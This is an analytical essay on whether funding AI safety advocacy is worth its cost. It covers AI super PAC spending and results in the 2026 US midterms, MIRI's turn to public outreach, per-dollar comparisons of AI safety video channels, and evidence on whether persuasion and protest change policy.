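Public First spent more than its rival in both races and lost both. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat was a less clear win for Leading the Future than it looked. Leading the Future may have made other politicians afraid to support regulation, but it didn't get an opponent of regulation into that seat.

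After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge's analysis of FEC records in late October found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future lost its three other competitive general election races, including the South Carolina Senate race, where two PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

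Gage lists nine candidates that Public First supported. All four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The Democrats included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Dickens had considered donating to both Wiener and Bores, and only Wiener reached Congress.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that also favours regulation, claimed 11 successes in 11 attempts to defeat candidates. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the attempts involved only ten candidates. Most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing between the parties.

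A political group can also achieve a perfect record by choosing easy races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A donor deciding whether to fund a political group should therefore compare its candidates' results with forecasters' expectations rather than just count its wins.

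The totals are still uncertain. Gage counts $72.3 million of spending by AI super PACs, while Sataua gives $79 million from a different tracker. On Gage's figures, groups that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million, about 1.6 times as much as the industry side and more than twice the former CAIP employee's guess for a whole year of AI safety advocacy. The claim that the safety side is hopelessly outspent was therefore wrong about these elections, though it still holds for lobbying.

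### Objections to advocacy

Some people oppose advocacy because they don't want to slow AI down. Delay could postpone medical advances, and advanced AI might help prevent other catastrophes. Dickens replies that a delay of a few decades matters little compared with the possible loss of all future generations. He adds that most people who study existential risk consider AI 10 to 100 times as dangerous as all other existential risks combined. This is a good reply if delay makes AI much safer, but it won't convince people who give future generations little weight.

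Others agree with the aim but fear a backlash. Dickens accepts that warnings about powerful AI have sometimes led people to found AI companies or call for a race with China. He thinks advocates can avoid this by saying that AI is dangerous whoever builds it. He also argues that if peaceful protests don't reduce public support, milder forms of advocacy probably don't either, but he has no direct evidence for this. The inference is shaky because protests are aimed at the public, whereas lobbying can backfire by losing the trust of one important official. Some people he respects believe that advocacy backfires by default, and he says he doesn't understand why.

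The midterms made partisan division a more serious concern. CAIP had built relationships with offices in both parties, and Public First funded candidates from both, but most of the Republicans it funded lost. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches in which Democratic winners attacked data centres and technology billionaires. If regulating AI becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans may oppose rules they would once have accepted.

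Dickens had expected Congress to become friendlier to regulation after the election, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Democrats did win control. But a bill still needs the signature of a Republican president or a two-thirds majority in each house. Advocates reply that AI would have become a political issue without them, and that careful groups can keep it from dividing the parties further. Local results give this some support, since voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, though opposing a nearby data centre is different from wanting controls on dangerous models.

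A clumsy group can also damage the reputation of everyone who works on AI safety. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, one bad half-hour meeting could use up a staffer's attention for the year. The former employee replied that good meetings increase interest, citing Representative Bill Foster, who spoke at CAIP's demonstration day and later attended other AI safety events. But Foster may have been interested already. Funders therefore have good reason to demand more skill from lobbyists than from researchers, whose failed projects seldom affect anyone else's, though it's unclear how much more.

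The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, according to White, but Brown won in November. Earlier research on lobbying also found that differences in resources explained little about who succeeded. Both findings seem to weaken the objection that industry will always win because it is richer, but companies can keep lobbying after an election, when the public is paying less attention.

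The damage from bad rules may be the hardest to undo. Dickens says legislators change laws all the time, but the former CAIP employee noted that Congress fully repeals less than one law per two-year term on average. Amendments are more common, and advocates can ask for laws that expire unless Congress renews them. CAIP also wrote provisions into its model bill to make the regulator easier to change. These precautions work less well for a federal law that overrides state rules, because such a law stops states from correcting Congress's mistakes while it is in force.

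National rules could also slow careful American companies while reckless foreign ones continue. Dickens thinks governments can avoid this and prefers international rules for that reason, but he doesn't explain how to get them. In his later essay on donations, he says he has no idea how to make global regulation happen.

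## What public outreach achieves for its cost

MIRI believes that alarming the public and political leaders is the way to get international rules on AI, and it gave up most of its technical research to do this.

### MIRI's change of strategy

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI worked mainly on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced a new strategy. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. But policymakers had begun to discuss extinction since the release of ChatGPT, and governments seemed more likely to act than before. MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI also planned to explain the danger to a broad audience and continue some research at a lower priority.

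MIRI lowered its estimate of what more research could achieve and raised its estimate of what persuasion could, though its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says it is more hopeful about international agreements only "relatively speaking". The goal of that persuasion, according to Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Because the argument is about marginal value, someone who thinks alignment research is going well could agree with MIRI about public opinion and still prefer to fund research.

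The largest project so far is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, published in September 2025. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares's interviews drew millions of views and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

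The book cost MIRI far more than it earned. The institute spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, most of it on governance. In December 2025 MIRI set out to raise $6 million and raised $3.4 million, of which $1.6 million was a matching grant from SFF. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz also supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving's large technical grants, so he evidently doesn't see MIRI's work and technical research as rivals.

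MIRI's evidence that the book worked comes mostly from its staff's conversations. Staff found policymakers easier to talk to than a year earlier, and strangers better informed. But AI also advanced a great deal in that year, so people might have become more worried even without the book. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's effect confidently, and hoped to hire someone to measure which messages work.

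One reader of the 2024 announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. The second part looks wrong for the field as a whole, since the number of technical trainees has grown to thousands a year. Another reader wondered whether staff hired for their technical skills could do policy and communications work. A member of MIRI's communications team also acknowledged that MIRI can do only limited work in Washington because it is a 501(c)(3) charity.

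Others worried about tone, including one supporter who thought an essay by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was unprofessional and would put readers off. Yudkowsky accepts that this may happen to some people, but told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that somebody has to describe what is happening "and then see how the world responds". MIRI regards this bluntness as its main advantage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander recalls that when he asked why he should fund MIRI instead of groups with more conventional credentials, the answer was "moral clarity".

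### What a dollar buys in viewing time

Donors can compare video makers more easily than books or speeches, because YouTube records how long people watch. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a unit for this purpose, the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* is the value of the audience, where 1 is a person chosen at random from the world's population. *Qf* is how well a minute of the video conveys its message, compared with an average minute by Robert Miles, who has long made AI safety videos. *Qm* measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches the one the donor wants to spread. Abramovitch and Chen divided the total by the cost of the videos, including unpaid time at its market value and subtracting any income from advertising and sponsors.

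They found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote existing videos buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement also buys about 8, or 24 if each American viewer is counted as three average people. Neither the YouTube nor the Super Bowl estimate includes the cost of making the video. On these numbers, MIRI's November 2026 campaign of cinema and outdoor advertising is an expensive way to hold people's attention, though it may reach people who would never choose to watch a video about AI risk.

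Robert Miles's channel shows how much the result depends on what one counts. Abramovitch and Chen first estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes and a cost of $1 million, or ten years at $100,000 a year. They set *Qf* and *Qm* at 1 and *Qa* at 12, so the calculation is

31,600,000 × 12 ÷ 1,000,000 = 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

Miles replied that viewers had actually watched 46.4 million minutes on his channel. He estimated another 97.3 million minutes for his videos with Computerphile, a larger channel, and put his total funding at only about $300,000.

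| Minutes counted | Cost | Minutes per dollar | After multiplying by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate: 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| His own channel: 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| With Computerphile: 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| With Computerphile: 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The last figure is 15 times the first, but it is probably too high because it leaves out Computerphile's own costs and the value of Miles's unpaid work. Chen defended the $1 million by saying it included that work. Even at that cost, counting all the videos makes Miles look more than four times as cost-effective as he did at first.

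The factor of 12 is open to question too. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them visitors to a venue and a regular social event in San Francisco, to name AI safety video makers. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. This is good evidence that Miles brings people into the field, but a donor who wants to change how the public votes, rather than build the field, has little reason to count one of his viewers as 12 people. Without the factor, his channel falls well behind some others.

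Using minutes as the unit also favours long videos. Dickens suspected that a viewer's first minute matters far more than the hundredth, and he ranked the channels again by views per dollar. A TikTok account run by Michaël Trazzi came first with 217 views per dollar, while Miles had 7. Abramovitch replied that people seldom act on a video lasting a minute or less. Drew Spartz, who makes long videos about AI, supported him by noting that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video, presumably because it sells less. That is a reason to give short videos less weight, although a first encounter with the idea of AI risk could have value that advertisers don't pay for.

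Abramovitch and Chen measured average results, and an additional dollar may achieve less than the average. They also looked at channels that had survived, so their figures don't show what happens when a donor funds a beginner. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* proposes to train 20 new creators full-time for three months and justifies the expense with an average of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. If most beginners fail to find an audience, the fellowship will do much worse than that, unless one big success makes up for the rest.

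Results vary widely even for an experienced team. 80,000 Hours released two long videos in 2025. It expected at most 50,000 views for the first, which got 8.9 million.

| | *AI 2027* video | *MechaHitler* video |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
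| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Both videos were cheap per hour watched, but 80,000 Hours thinks an hour of watching could be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website. Viewing time worth one hour of reading therefore cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first video, and between about $1.20 and $117 for the second. The team has little data on who watched or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards, and calls this its biggest open question.

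### Whether messages change minds

Viewing time is useful only if it affects what people think or do. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard, spent 35 minutes discussing counterarguments raised by the physicist Greg Kestin, and then took audience questions. Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

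Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of them raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and the rest didn't change theirs. The average rise was largest, at 12 percentage points, among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

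This is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The rise to 96% afterwards amounts to two or three people. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and there was no control group. Some people may have given higher answers because they knew what he wanted to hear. Forty others answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise falls from 6.4 points to 4.4. Kestin and Soares didn't survey anyone again later, so they couldn't tell how long the change lasted.

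The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about existential risks, reports a larger effect. It surveyed people about its articles and videos and found that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. Its founder described this rate as persistent and estimated that the group's work in traditional media yields 254 minutes of reading per dollar. He assumed that people spend 57 seconds reading a short article and 123 seconds reading a long one, so a dollar reaches between 124 and 267 readers. If 22% of them change their minds, that is 27 to 59 people per dollar.

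At that price, $1 million would convince at least 27 million people, which is hard to believe. The founder thought his readership figures might be too high, because he based them mostly on newspapers' circulation. People who read an article for a survey probably also pay more attention than people leafing through a newspaper. But the observatory also tested Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay, and one commenter on MIRI's new strategy, writing on the group's behalf, called the results "actually pretty good". That counts somewhat against the fear that blunt warnings mostly repel readers.

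### From opinion to policy

Changing public opinion may achieve little, even if the change lasts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a series of polls in which most Americans favoured regulating AI, and a few repeated polls in which concern had grown. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than three years later, no federal bill on the most dangerous systems had enough votes to pass. Persuading another few per cent of the public to agree would probably change little, but outreach might do more by getting people who already agree to care enough to vote on the issue or contact their representatives.

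Some videos get people to act. The channel Siliconversations devoted a video to asking viewers to email their representatives, and about 80,000 views led to roughly 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. Trazzi, who had spoken to staff at ControlAI, said this was many more than the group got from a collaboration with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel. He attributed the difference to how relentlessly Siliconversations repeated the request. Rational Animations would almost certainly have looked better if the comparison had used viewer minutes. Nobody has shown what effect the emails had on the politicians who received them.

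The best evidence that public pressure affects politicians comes from protests. Economists studied the US Tea Party's first national rallies, held on 15 April 2009, by comparing places where it rained with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain keeps protesters at home but has no other obvious connection with politics, so the comparison works much like a randomized experiment. Where it stayed dry, rallies were larger and Republicans did better in the 2010 midterms, gaining well over one vote for each extra protester. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards.

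The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests, while violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans. These results fit Dickens's view that protests work in some contexts. They also make it harder to defend the judgment of the 2024 survey's respondents, who put a lower value on mass protests than on one typical researcher. But the 1960s protests and the Tea Party both brought out hundreds of thousands of people, and the Tea Party had a major party ready to adopt its demands. A few dozen people outside an AI company's office may have no such effect.

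Evidence therefore exists for each step from video views to policy, but it comes from different campaigns. Video makers can show that people watch, and a few small studies suggest that some viewers change their minds. The protest research, which concerns other causes, covers the steps from pressure to votes and from votes to legislators' behaviour. The evidence is weakest for the step in between, from a changed opinion about AI to pressure that a politician notices.

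Without that step, we can only work out how much outreach would have to achieve to be worth its cost. At the median exchange rates in the 2024 survey, the $160,000 that 80,000 Hours spent on its first video is worth 1.3 researchers, while a law that improves US policy by one standard deviation is worth 520. The video would therefore break even if it raised that law's chance of passing by a quarter of a percentage point. MIRI's $3.2 million outreach budget would have to raise it by about five percentage points. These are the effects needed in a single year, but a book or video may influence people for longer.

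Events can also reach far more people than any outreach budget. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows the post with 169 million views, 19 times as many as the first 80,000 Hours video, although a view on X may last only a second. Within a week the news site Zeteo had commissioned one essay supporting the warnings and one opposing them. Soares wrote the supporting essay, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026). One benefit of MIRI's spending on the book may be a spokesman whom editors think of when something alarming happens.

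Outreach may also work too slowly. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence so soon that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or drastic slowdown within six to 12 months. He argues that most people doing non-technical safety work are following plans unlikely to produce results by then, and that they should press AI companies directly or lobby the government of California. He would lobby in Washington only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, a new video channel that needs two years to build an audience is nearly worthless, though existing channels could still help by asking viewers to act at once. Someone who expects superintelligence to take a decade or more has much better reason to fund outreach that changes opinion slowly.

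### Public pressure and party politics

Holly Elmore, one of the experts McLean interviewed, thinks too many people in AI safety hope to steer the technology through private deals and clever strategies. She cites their part in founding OpenAI and Anthropic, which were supposed to build AI safely voluntarily. She considers public pressure more reliable because an official or executive can abandon a private understanding unnoticed, while a large number of voters is harder to ignore.

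A campaign aimed at voters could turn AI safety into one party's cause. Elmore accepts that risk but thinks the benefits are greater. She would present the dispute as a handful of companies against everyone else, since those companies would take most of the gains while the whole world bore the danger. MIRI had some success in appealing to both sides, and people as far apart politically as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed its book. Some commenters on 80,000 Hours' second video, about the misbehaviour of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, complained that it was too hard on Musk and others that it was too soft, but few seemed angry.

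But campaigners lose control of such a message once politicians adopt it. The Democrats' attacks on technology billionaires after the midterms were close to Elmore's framing but much more partisan. A message that appeals only to Democrats could keep supporters of regulation from passing a federal law, which still needs Republican support, but could help them pass one in California, where Democrats control the legislature.
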